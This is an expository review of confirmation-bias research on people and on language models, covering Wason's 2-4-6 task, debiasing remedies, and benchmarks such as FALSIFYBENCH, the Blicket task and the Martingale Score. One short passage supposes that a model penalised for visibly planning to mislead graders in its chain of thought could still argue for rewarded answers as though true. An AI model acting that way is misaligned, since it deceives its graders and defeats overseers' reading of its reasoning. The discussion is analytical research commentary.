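Wason chose a rule that puts most people in the top row. Outside the laboratory, people rarely know which row they are in, and Klayman and Ha show that a positive test is often more likely than a negative one to refute a wrong hypothesis. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor's hypothesis about who has it also picks out 100 people, 60 of them correctly. Examining one of the people the hypothesis picks out is a positive test, and it refutes the hypothesis 40% of the time. Examining one of the other 9,900 people is a negative test, and it refutes the hypothesis only about 0.4% of the time, because only 40 of them have the disease.

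In general, if the hypothesis and the truth each cover a share p of all cases, then

chance that a positive test refutes ÷ chance that a negative test refutes = (1 − p) ÷ p

When p = 0.01, as for the disease, the ratio is 99. The advantage disappears when p reaches one half. The formula also assumes that the hypothesis is about the right size. That assumption didn't hold for Wason's students, whose hypotheses were much narrower than his rule.

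The two tests also reveal different errors. A positive test can find someone the doctor wrongly counted as ill, and a negative test can find someone the doctor missed. With a dangerous infection, missed cases may matter so much that negative tests are worth doing even though they rarely find one.

The share of positive tests is therefore a poor measure of bias by itself, both for people and for the language models now given the same task. Experimenters also have to report how broad the hidden rules were. Klayman and Ha think people use positive tests by default, rather than because they have worked any of this out, and do so even in tasks like Wason's where such tests fail.

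### Bringing the alternative to mind

Telling people to try to refute their own hypothesis has had mixed results. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) describes experiments in which Michael Gorman and colleagues told people to test cases they expected to be wrong. The instruction helped in a card game but not in the standard 2-4-6 task, where it should have helped if people failed because they were unwilling to be wrong.

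Changing the question works better. In the Dual-Goal version, people look for two rules, one for Dax sets and one for Med sets. Dax sets are the increasing ones, and all other sets are Med. Ball and Gale (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task*, give a success rate of over 60% for this version and about 20% for the standard one. Yet Klayman and Ha point out that people given the Dual-Goal instructions use even fewer negative tests than usual. Participants run positive tests of both rules, and a positive test of the Med rule can reveal an error in the Dax rule.

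Ball and Gale found the same improvement when they called the two kinds of set "fits" and "does not fit", so the neutral names did not cause the improvement. The instructions seemed to work by getting people to try at least one descending set. A later experiment described by Branchini and colleagues supports this. About 75% of people succeeded when their example of a Med set was 6-4-2, compared with about 34% for 9-8-1 and about 20% for 4-4-4.

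Branchini and colleagues tested their own remedy, Think-in-Opposites training, on 180 people divided at random into three groups of 60. The first group learned to list the properties of 2-4-6, name the opposite of each and use the opposites to make new sets. The second only listed the properties and used those to make new sets. The third had no training. Everyone had three chances to announce the rule. It took Think-in-Opposites training to raise the success rate to 78%, compared with 38% for those who only listed properties and 37% for those with no training. The Think-in-Opposites group tried fewer sets before each announcement than the untrained group, so extra testing doesn't explain the gain.

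A descending set gets the answer "no". Wason had already noted that this answer cannot refute "increasing by two", because that rule also excludes descending sets, but it can suggest that direction matters. These remedies seem to help mainly by giving people an idea they lacked, and less by making them readier to abandon the one they had. This limits how much the remedies can be expected to help with other problems. The key to this puzzle happens to be the obvious opposite of "ascending", but a chemist's missing theory may not be the opposite of any theory on the chemist's list.

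### How people mark evidence they dislike

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper studied a question on which people take sides, unlike the 2-4-6 task, where people don't care what the rule is. From 151 Stanford students they selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. One study compared murder rates before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so neither side could prefer a study just because its method was better.

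Guess and Coppock (2020) set out the original results and repeated the experiment. In the original experiment, supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 and the other study at −1.6, on a scale from −8 to 8. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. The students first saw only each study's result, and both sides said they had moved toward it. After they read about the methods, along with criticisms and replies, supporters said that both studies had made them more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said that both had made them less so.

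When Guess and Coppock ran the same procedure with 118 people online, the gaps in ratings were at least as large as the original ones. They still reject the conclusion that mixed evidence polarises people. The original experiment had no control group, and it asked people to report how much their attitudes had changed. Replications that measured attitudes before and after found no polarisation. In their own experiment, Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for each side, and both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they received. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) had found that genuine polarisation happens but is infrequent.

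The evidence for biased marking is solid, but the evidence for the backlash mostly is not. Marking an unwelcome study harshly is not necessarily a mistake, but checking only unwelcome studies for flaws is a double standard that violates Bayes' rule. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments against their beliefs, try harder to refute them and then judge them weaker. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, a review posted on an online forum, describes similar work by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, whose most committed and knowledgeable participants spent 25 to 50% longer on unwelcome arguments, mostly criticizing them.

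The same review estimates typical sizes for these effects. People rate welcome evidence about 8 to 16% higher than unwelcome evidence. When they choose what to read, they favour material that agrees with them by odds of about 1.9 to 1. They also remember welcome evidence up to about 10% better, though some experiments find no difference or the reverse. The review suggests that the effects multiply, because each stage feeds the next. That is plausible, but any figure for the combined effect would be a guess, since these experiments measure one stage at a time.

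### Considering the opposite

In 1984 Lord and Lepper, now with Elizabeth Preston, tried to remove the bias seen in the death penalty experiment. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the study had come out the other way. The second instruction reduced the bias more. Making the opposite possibility more prominent also helped in a parallel experiment, which used questions for finding out about someone's personality.

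The instructions' different effects make sense if people already think they are being fair. Telling them to be fair then gives them nothing new to do, but asking about the opposite result gives them a specific comparison to make, which directly targets the double standard.

Later tests found smaller or less consistent benefits. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* applied the technique to anchoring, the pull of an initial figure on later estimates. Participants who had seen a high figure for a supplier's past performance rated its costs at 6.21. Those who also considered the opposite rated them at 5.75, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Their stated chance of using the supplier again was also lower, at 68% rather than 74%, but their ratings of service barely differed. The cost and reuse results reach the usual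 threshold for significance only if one assumes in advance that the technique cannot raise the ratings.

It is also unclear whether considering the opposite makes people more accurate. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two explanations for the technique's effect. People may split the difference between their first view and its opposite, or they may feel less certain and settle on a middle answer. Either response helps people whose views were too extreme but harms those who were right. For example, a person who averages a justified confidence of 0.95 with its opposite, 0.05, ends up at 0.5. Most experiments on the technique count movement toward the middle as success, so their results can't show whether people became fairer or just more timid.

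As with the Dual-Goal task, people may benefit from being given an alternative that they would not have produced themselves. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* studied beliefs that outlast the evidence for them. Participants read about a research study and then learned that it was made up. Some were then asked to write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis, while others were given three to think about. The paper reports that supplying the arguments worked, as did training people to be aware of the bias.

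### How long training lasts and how far it carries

An instruction works only while someone is there to give it, but the effects of training might last longer. Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested this in 2015. In one of their computer games, the player searches for a missing neighbour, makes judgments along the way and gets personal feedback on biases, including confirmation bias. Other participants watched an instructional video. The games reduced measured bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by about 19% at both points. Participants also improved on kinds of problem that the training had not covered.

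These participants knew that they were taking a test of bias, so Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) hid the test in ordinary coursework. They gave similar training to 290 graduate students, who also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students' timetables determined whether they had the training before or after the case. Those trained first were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. The timetables did not assign students truly at random, and the experiment covered only one case, but it is the best evidence that such training affects a decision when nothing reminds people of the training.

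Other training has not carried over to new types of problem. *'Consider the Opposite'* (van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues, 2020) compared different kinds of feedback in lessons on confirmation bias and found no difference between the groups on such problems. Students of critical thinking often improve on the problems they practise but not on ones that look different. The game may have done better because it combined practice with personal feedback, but these studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

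### Intelligence and self-knowledge do not cure it

Clever people probably need training as much as others do. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed the evidence in 2013 and found that "myside bias", the tendency to handle evidence in a way that favours one's own opinion, has very little relation to intelligence. Stanovich and West had asked American students about a car eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in other cars. About 78% wanted to ban it from American roads when it was German, but only about 51% thought Germany should ban it when it was American. Students with higher test scores showed the same gap.

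Dan Kahan and colleagues made the stronger claim that skill with numbers makes political bias worse. They showed 1,111 American adults a table of results for a skin cream. In one version, 223 users got better and 75 got worse, while 107 non-users got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of users improved, against 84% of non-users, but the cream looks good at first because 223 is the largest number. People who were good with numbers got this right more often. The researchers also presented the same figures as results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In that case, skill helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's politics, so the most numerate people were the most divided.

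Kahan called this "motivated numeracy", and many writers have cited it as proof that intelligence increases bias. But the forum review reports that effects of this kind have failed to replicate, and in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. The evidence still supports the more modest finding that intelligence does not reliably reduce the bias. An engineer therefore can't assume that a model will become fairer as it becomes more capable, though the studies of people give no reason to expect it to become less fair either.

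Knowing about the bias helps only so much, because people see bias in others more readily than in themselves. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross trace it to people judging others by what they do but looking inward to check their own reasoning. Since the bias works without their noticing, they find only what feel like good reasons. West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich reported in 2012 that more intelligent people had blind spots at least as large as other people's, and that people who admitted to being biased were no better at avoiding the biases.

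So people's own reports that they have checked themselves for bias are poor evidence that their judgments are unbiased. The training games suggest that feedback on particular judgments from someone who can see the right answer is a better source of evidence.

### Reasoning as a tool for argument

In 2011, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that people reason one-sidedly because reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments. Under their argumentative theory, speakers benefit from looking for support because they need to persuade, and listeners benefit from being demanding because they need protection from bad arguments. The theory predicts that people will produce weak, one-sided arguments but judge other people's arguments well, and that they will reason better in groups whose members disagree.

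Some of the evidence fits closely. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, about one in ten people working alone solved a four-card logic puzzle, compared with about three in four groups. Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2016. They asked people to solve reasoning problems and justify their answers. Later they showed each person answers and arguments supposedly from someone else, one of which was actually the person's own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when it was wrong, so they weren't merely dismissing arguments they thought were someone else's.

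The death penalty experiment counts against the prediction that people judge other people's arguments well, because the students in it judged other people's research one-sidedly. Edwards and Smith found the same with arguments. Mercier and Sperber can reply that someone who already holds an opinion reads an opposing argument the way an opponent would, looking for a rebuttal. This is reasonable, but it limits their claim to questions on which the listener has no firm view. The group results are limited too, because in the card puzzle one member who sees the answer can prove it to the others, which is rarely possible in a dispute about policy or a new scientific theory.

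Other critics question the theory's account of what reasoning is for. The psychologist Jonathan Evans replied that people also reason alone, to imagine the consequences of a choice before making it, which is valuable whether or not anyone needs persuading. Another puzzle is why speakers don't anticipate objections, since doing so would surely persuade more people. Mercier and Sperber answer that in conversation it takes less effort to offer the first decent reason and improve it when somebody objects. If so, one-sidedness does little harm when an opponent is present but more when a person reasons alone, and this part of the theory doesn't depend on its account of how reasoning evolved.

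William von Hippel and Robert Trivers, also writing in 2011, give persuasion a different role. They argue that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, since a liar who believes the lie shows no nervousness and doesn't have to keep track of both the lie and the truth. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of this in 2019. They gave people an intelligence test and told some that they could later earn money by convincing others they had done well. Those people became more confident about their results, and greater confidence made people more convincing. The experiment shows that a reason to persuade can inflate belief, but not that self-deception evolved for this purpose.

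### Which human causes a machine could lack

These experiments point to several causes of biased reasoning, and engineers do not have to copy all of them. Concern for reputation is the easiest to leave out, but training can supply a substitute if graders prefer answers that sound confident or mark a model down for changing its position. Von Hippel and Trivers's argument could then apply in a new form. A model has no nervous expression to give it away, but its developers may read its chain of thought. If they penalise it for openly planning there to mislead the grader, it could still score well by arguing for the rewarded answer as though it were true.

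Group identity is similar. The Stanford students belonged to a side before they read either study, while a language model has no party, country or friends to be loyal to. But people with such loyalties wrote its training text, and a developer who tells the model to play a partisan is asking it to reproduce their arguments. Leaving out that instruction is easier than removing the partisan text from the training data.

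A machine can store every result and look it up exactly, which should help against the selective recall Kunda describes. Better memory would have done little for Wason's students, who had everything on paper, because a complete record doesn't help a reasoner who never asks which other rules would fit it.

Testing a theory takes people effort, and Wason's unsuccessful students announced a rule after fewer than four tests on average. A computer can run a thousand tests without getting bored, and it can spend as long examining a welcome result as an unwelcome one. Whether it does depends on its budget and training. A developer who pays for every token has a reason to reward short answers, which may teach the model to stop at the first explanation that fits.

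## Rule-discovery experiments on which tests models choose

A model that stops at the first explanation that fits would do badly at Wason's 2-4-6 task, where a wrong rule can pass every test that uses numbers fitting that rule. Jhaveri and colleagues adapted the task for language models. Their program gives the model three whole numbers between −99 and 100 that fit a hidden rule. The model guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers, is told whether they fit the hidden rule, and guesses again, for up to 45 rounds. It is never told whether its guesses are right. An episode counts as a success if any guess is right, even if the model later drops it.

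The 16 hidden rules came in groups of four, and each starting triple fitted all four rules in its group. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". Each group had five starting triples, so each model played 80 episodes. Another language model turned every guess into a short program, which determined whether the next test was positive or negative. Like Wason, Jhaveri and colleagues measured bias by dividing the number of negative tests by the number of positive ones. They treat a lower ratio as a sign of stronger bias.

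### Longer reasoning, fewer negative tests

Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight different models but count them as eleven, because they ran three of them both with and without "thinking mode", in which the model writes a long chain of thought before each reply.

| Model | Success without thinking mode | Ratio | Success with thinking mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
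| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 0.37 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | – | – | 35% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | – | – | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 73% | 0.66 |

Every ratio is below 1, so every model ran more positive tests than negative ones. Wason's students averaged well above 1 if their first announced rule was right and well below 1 if it was wrong. But Wason tested a small group on a single rule, and the students chose when to announce a rule and learned at once if it was wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues didn't test people on their version, so the table can't show whether models are more biased than people.

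A low ratio is not always a mistake either, because a positive test is the way to refute a hypothesis that is too broad. Jhaveri and colleagues describe their hidden rules as generally broad, but one is "all cube numbers", which only about one in 11,000 triples satisfies. A model that guessed "at least one odd number" in that episode would find its mistake fastest with a positive test, such as 3, 5, 7.

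Thinking mode raised success in all three Qwen3 models while cutting their ratio by more than half, so the improvement must have come from something other than negative tests, perhaps from better use of the answers. Some models without thinking mode learned almost nothing from testing. GPT-4o, for example, solved nine episodes, all with a guess it made before its first test, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58, only seven of them that way.

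Across models and prompts, a higher ratio was still associated with more success, but this did not hold within every model. In thinking mode, the two smaller Qwen3 models had a lower ratio in the episodes they solved than in those they failed.

A model may also run positive tests for reasons other than favouring its hypothesis. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on another of Wason's puzzles, the selection task, where the solver chooses what to check to find out whether an if-then rule holds. The models' errors resembled matching bias, a tendency to pick items that share words with the rule and to ignore the word "not". Similarly, a model may propose even numbers as a test because it has just written the phrase "even numbers".

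### A game that rewards negative tests

In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) point out that Jhaveri and colleagues did not track how each guess related to the hidden rule. *FALSIFYBENCH* introduces a game designed so that the player's first guess is usually too narrow. The game uses categories of things instead of numbers, partly because models have very likely read about the 2-4-6 task. A model that recognises the task may also remember its lesson, and would then look less biased than it is elsewhere.

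In one game the hidden rule is "animal", and the player sees a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and *Tarsius glis* (a small primate). All three are vertebrates, so suppose the player guesses "vertebrates". A positive test, such as an eagle, a salmon and a frog, can never expose the mistake, because every vertebrate is an animal and so conforms to the hidden rule. A negative test with an ant, a crab and an earthworm would expose it, because they conform without being vertebrates. A negative test with an oak, a hammer and a cloud would not, because they fit neither the guess nor the hidden rule.

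Twelve models played 100 such games of up to 20 turns each. On each turn, the player either stated its current hypothesis and tested three items, or guessed the rule and learned whether it was right. A separate copy of the same model gave the answers. A human annotator checked a sample of the answers, and the copies' errors had little effect on which players won.

GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games (75%), followed by GPT-OSS-120B (68%). The best model without a long chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. Two small reasoning models, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-Nano, won 21% and 12%. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, 39% of GPT-5-Mini's and 24% of GPT-OSS-20B's, compared with 66 to 82% for the models without a long chain of thought. These models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test people.

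Across the twelve models, the correlation between the share of positive tests and success was −0.78. A regression on all 1,200 games gave an estimated win rate of about 88% for a typical model running only negative tests and about 10% for one running only positive tests. The difference also appeared within single models. For example, positive tests made up 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in the games it won and 50% in the games it lost.

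This doesn't prove that positive tests caused the losses, because some games were harder than others. When the hidden rule was "artifact", models won least often and ran the most positive tests, so difficulty could have produced both. A player that has run out of good ideas may also fall back on positive tests of bad ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose games in which negative tests work best, so the results are little evidence about problems where the first guess tends to be too broad.

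### Refuting a hypothesis without finding a better one

Bertolazzi and colleagues also had GPT-5-Mini label how each hypothesis related to the hidden rule. For nearly every model, the hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the test turns. They used the labels to calculate how often a test refuted the player's hypothesis, which ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. The rate was much lower for models that ran more positive tests. But GPT-OSS-20B did not win the most games, so refuting hypotheses more often was not enough to make a model the most successful player.

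A game that GPT-5.2-Chat lost shows why. The hidden rule was "artifact", and the model saw a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. It first guessed that the items were devices with coils. Its second test (capacitor, resistor, diode) refuted that guess, and its third (gear, spring, pulley) refuted the idea that the items had to be electrical. Later it learned that a rock, a tree and a river did not fit the rule, while a desk, a sofa and a lamp did. By then "man-made objects" was consistent with every answer, but the model never guessed it and offered "non-living things" and "countable nouns" instead.

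Nine of the player's fourteen tests were negative, so a preference for positive tests doesn't explain this loss. The player also misread a result. It wondered whether the words had to contain the letter "o", tested "chair", "car" and "computer", and learned that all three fit the rule. This refuted the hypothesis, because "chair" and "car" don't contain an "o", but the player counted the result as support and gave the hypothesis as its guess.

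GPT-5.2-Chat guessed rules about spelling or syllables in 92% of the games it lost. Its hypotheses were also 27 percentage points more likely in lost games than in won games to cover some cases that fit the hidden rule and some that didn't. These losses look more like a failure to come up with the right rule, known as the problem of unconceived alternatives, than a refusal to test.

### The human remedies as prompts

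If running too few negative tests causes failure, getting a model to run more should help. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two remedies that work on people. With the Dual-Goal prompt, the model also had to state a rule for the triples that don't fit. With the Think-in-Opposites prompt, it had to reverse one feature of the example and test the result.

The reported average rise in success from 42% to 56% covers only the models in thinking mode. Their average success rose from 42% to 55% with Think-in-Opposites and to 57% with Dual-Goal, and their ratios rose as well. Without thinking mode, average success rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal, and the ratio did not change significantly.

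Dual-Goal helped far more with some rules than others. For the models in thinking mode, success on rules about signs, such as "all negative", rose from 14% to 72% on average, while success on rules about properties such as being prime or a cube fell from 65% to 57%. Asking for the opposite of a rule may help most when the opposite is obvious, as it was with descending numbers in the experiments on people. But the prompt doesn't seem to work in quite the same way on models, which ran relatively more negative tests with it, whereas people given the Dual-Goal task run even fewer than usual.

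Another experiment separates running negative tests from thinking of the right rule. Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models in thinking mode a list of twelve possible rules, told them all were equally likely, and allowed four tests and five guesses. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio in the two larger models, to about 2, but their success rates stayed between 77% and 79%. The smallest model's success rate rose from 69% to 78%. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy to leave much room for improvement. Five different guesses from the list would succeed 42% of the time without any tests. The prompt may also help partly by leading models to think of new rules, which matters less when they already have a list.

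### The Blicket task

Psychologists devised the Blicket task to study how children work out causes. A player puts objects on a machine to find out which ones, called blickets, make it light up. Under an OR rule, any one blicket is enough, while an AND rule requires all of them. With four objects, there are 16 possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, which makes 32 hypotheses. A perfect test halves the number that remain, so it takes at least five tests to get from 32 to one.

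In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave the task to models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models did systematically worse with AND rules than with OR rules. A program that always picked the most informative action solved both kinds in about the same number of steps, so the AND rules weren't inherently harder. With eight objects, some models at times narrowed down the hypotheses more slowly than a program acting at random.

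To find out whether the models' mistakes came from bad tests or bad conclusions, GX-Chen and colleagues gave them the results collected by the ideal program. All the models improved on AND rules, so their own poor tests had been part of the problem. But all except DeepSeek-R1 still made a substantial number of mistakes, even though only one hypothesis fitted the results. Expecting an OR rule at the start may be a sensible prior, but it is a mistake to keep answering as if OR were possible after the evidence has ruled it out. The gap between AND and OR rules closed when the researchers had models list many hypotheses and choose actions to eliminate as many as possible.

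GX-Chen and colleagues also compared the models with people in earlier experiments who had only watched someone else's tests. Like adults, most of the models favoured OR rules even when the evidence pointed to AND, while four-year-olds followed the evidence. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), adults ran their own tests. When the rule was AND, they picked exactly the right objects 69% of the time, compared with 45% for adults who only watched. Experiments in which people only watch may therefore exaggerate the adult bias.

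They gave six models the same task, with four objects, and renamed the blickets "nexioms" to make the puzzle less familiar. This table shows how many players found both the objects and the rule:

| Player | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who ran their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
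| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Samiei and colleagues gave models and adults the same task. On AND rules, GPT-5, a 2025 model, did better than the ordinary participants, and when it succeeded it needed slightly fewer tests on average (10.4 compared with 11.2). The other five models did worse than the adults. GPT-5's 24 trials were four repeats of six puzzles, so they are weaker evidence than trials from 24 separate people would be. The researchers emphasise that even strong models generally fell short of "top" human players on AND rules, but they selected those players for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them.

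Success with such a tidy machine may not carry over to messier problems. In *CausalGame* (2026), 29 agents designed their own experiments in games with biased samples, noisy measurements and hidden causes, and consistently failed to identify the causal relationships. Those games are hard for many reasons, so the failures are not evidence of confirmation bias in particular.

### Training a model to run different tests

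Jhaveri and colleagues tried to make the new way of testing last without the special prompt. They had a "teacher" model play 1,600 number games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt and collected all 72,000 of its test turns, with its reasoning, including those from games it lost. Then they replaced the special prompt with the ordinary one and fine-tuned a "student" model to reproduce what the teacher had written. They left out the turns in which the teacher guessed the rule, so the training targeted the choice of tests.

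After fine-tuning on its own transcripts, Qwen3-32B's score on new rules rose from 41% to 64%. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 21% to 35% with the same method, but the gain was just short of statistical significance. With the 32B model as its teacher, the 8B model reached 59%. Much of that gain came from having a larger teacher, because the 8B model reached 44% even when the teacher had used only the ordinary prompt.

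They then gave the models fine-tuned on their own transcripts a harder version of the Blicket task, with up to eight objects and an extra rule under which exactly one blicket must be on the machine. Success rose from 57% to 77% for the 32B model, but only from 32% to 34% for the 8B model, a difference that could easily be chance. The original 32B model reached 86% with a Think-in-Opposites prompt written for the task.

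The last test was competition mathematics. Whenever a model got a problem wrong, Jhaveri and colleagues told it so and let it retry, up to five times. The original 8B model eventually solved 33% of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, and the fine-tuned one solved 60%. On BeyondAIME, they solved 30% and 40%. The 32B model's gains, from 73% to 80% on AIME 2025 and from 52% to 54% on BeyondAIME, were not significant. Jhaveri and colleagues think the larger model had less room to improve.

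The training therefore carried over to the Blicket task only in the larger model and to mathematics only in the smaller one. If it had taught a general habit of doubting one's first idea, one would hope to see both effects in the same model. Jhaveri and colleagues also did not try the mathematics problems on a model fine-tuned on transcripts made with the ordinary prompt, so practice with long conversations could explain some of the gain. Because the models found out that each answer was wrong, the experiment tested whether they could find a new approach, which is easier than noticing that they need one.

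### When to stop testing

A reasoner also has to decide when it has tested enough. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, examined this in 2026 with a version of the card game Eleusis. The model plays one card at a time from a hand of twelve and learns whether the card fits a secret rule, such as "only red cards" or "alternate between odd and even ranks". On every turn it states its best guess and its confidence, and chooses whether to submit the guess. It loses one point for each extra turn and two for each wrong submission.

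If a guess has probability p of being right, submitting it saves one point with probability p and loses two points otherwise. Submitting is worthwhile when p > 2(1 − p), or when p is above two thirds. A model that follows this rule will lose points if its stated confidence is too high. When models reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. Most models partly made up for this by rarely submitting a guess unless they reported at least 80% confidence.

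Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average scores, 17.3 and 17.0 out of 30. Even a perfect player could not reach 30, because it has to use turns for tests. GPT-5.2 Pro was the best calibrated and almost never submitted a wrong guess, but it lost points through caution, waiting an average of 4.6 turns after finding the right rule before submitting it.

Rabin and Schrag's model predicts that a reasoner who misreads unwelcome evidence as support will become overconfident. A reasoner will also be overconfident if it considers too few rules and puts all its confidence in the best of them. The Eleusis scores don't distinguish between these explanations, because Hugging Face measured whether the models' confidence was justified, not how each new card changed it.

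## Experiments on how models revise a first opinion

An overconfident model may have started too sure of its answer or become too sure while reasoning. Telling these apart requires measuring its belief more than once. He et al. did this for six models and calculated a Martingale Score, which measures how far a reasoner departs from the martingale property.

### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues had the models reason in steps about yes-or-no questions, then fitted a straight line to the changes in belief:

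change in belief = M × belief before the step + c

The slope M is the Martingale Score. Suppose M is 0.1 and the constant c is −0.05. On average, a belief of 0.8 rises by 0.03 per step and a belief of 0.2 falls by 0.03, which is belief entrenchment. If M is zero, the starting belief doesn't help predict the change. The direction of the change also depends on the constant. If M is still 0.1 but c is zero, a belief of 0.2 rises on average to 0.22, toward the middle, even though the score is the same.

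The questions came from three areas. Some were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket about events after the models' training data ended. Others were opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post a view and invite counter-arguments. For the rest, the models decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models could not look anything up, so their beliefs changed only through reasoning.

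A judge model, usually GPT-4o, rated the beliefs. One good reason not to ask the models themselves is that Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. But the judge was told to give its own probability, as an independent observer, before the first step and after each one. The score therefore measures how far the model's text moves a reader, which may differ from how far the model's own belief moved. Two people each rated about 20 problems in the judge's place, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72.

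The scores in this table are averages over the six models. The "critical" instruction told the model to consider that it might be wrong, and the "one-sided" instruction told it to argue only for its existing belief. In a debate, two copies of a model took opposite sides.

| Questions | Method | No instruction | Critical | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Chain of thought | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
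| Forecasting | Debate | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| r/ChangeMyView | Chain of thought | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| r/ChangeMyView | Debate | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Paper review | Chain of thought | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Paper review | Debate | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

When models used a chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instruction and area had a positive score. Each score covers a single step, so the drift can add up over a long chain. Telling a model to be critical made little difference outside forecasting. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had significantly less drift than the others, which had similar amounts. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and He and colleagues did not study reasoning models systematically.

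The three negative scores all came from paper review with the one-sided instruction, which should have produced the most entrenchment. The judge's own first opinion may explain this. If a model argues stubbornly for a different view, it pushes the judge away from that opinion, and the score falls.

He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. Their forecasting scores support this, but in paper review the scores were higher with debate than without. Debate also may not make the debaters more moderate. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had models debate each other and found that both sides expected to win, although their chances of winning cannot add up to more than 100%.

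### When drift is an improvement

A reasoner can have a high Martingale Score without any bias. Suppose its first guess is 0.6 on half of the questions and 0.4 on the other half, and reasoning moves these to 0.8 and 0.2. The changes are +0.2 and −0.2, which differ by 0.4, and the starting beliefs differ by 0.2, so M is 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2. That is more than ten times any average in the table. Yet if the answer is yes for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, the final beliefs match those rates exactly, and reasoning has corrected first guesses that were too close to 0.5.

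The score is the same for this reasoner and for one that makes the same changes without good reason, but we can tell them apart by comparing their forecasts with the outcomes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. In this table, the "biased" reasoner's first guesses of 0.6 and 0.4 were already right.

| Reasoner | Martingale Score | Brier score before reasoning | Brier score after |
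|---|---|---|---|
| Timid at first, then corrected | 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Right at first, then biased | 2 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

He and colleagues compared Martingale Scores with Brier scores across their forecasting setups, each a combination of model, instruction and method. Setups with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25. For setups that used a chain of thought, the trend line rose from slightly below that level at a Martingale Score of zero to above it at 0.04.

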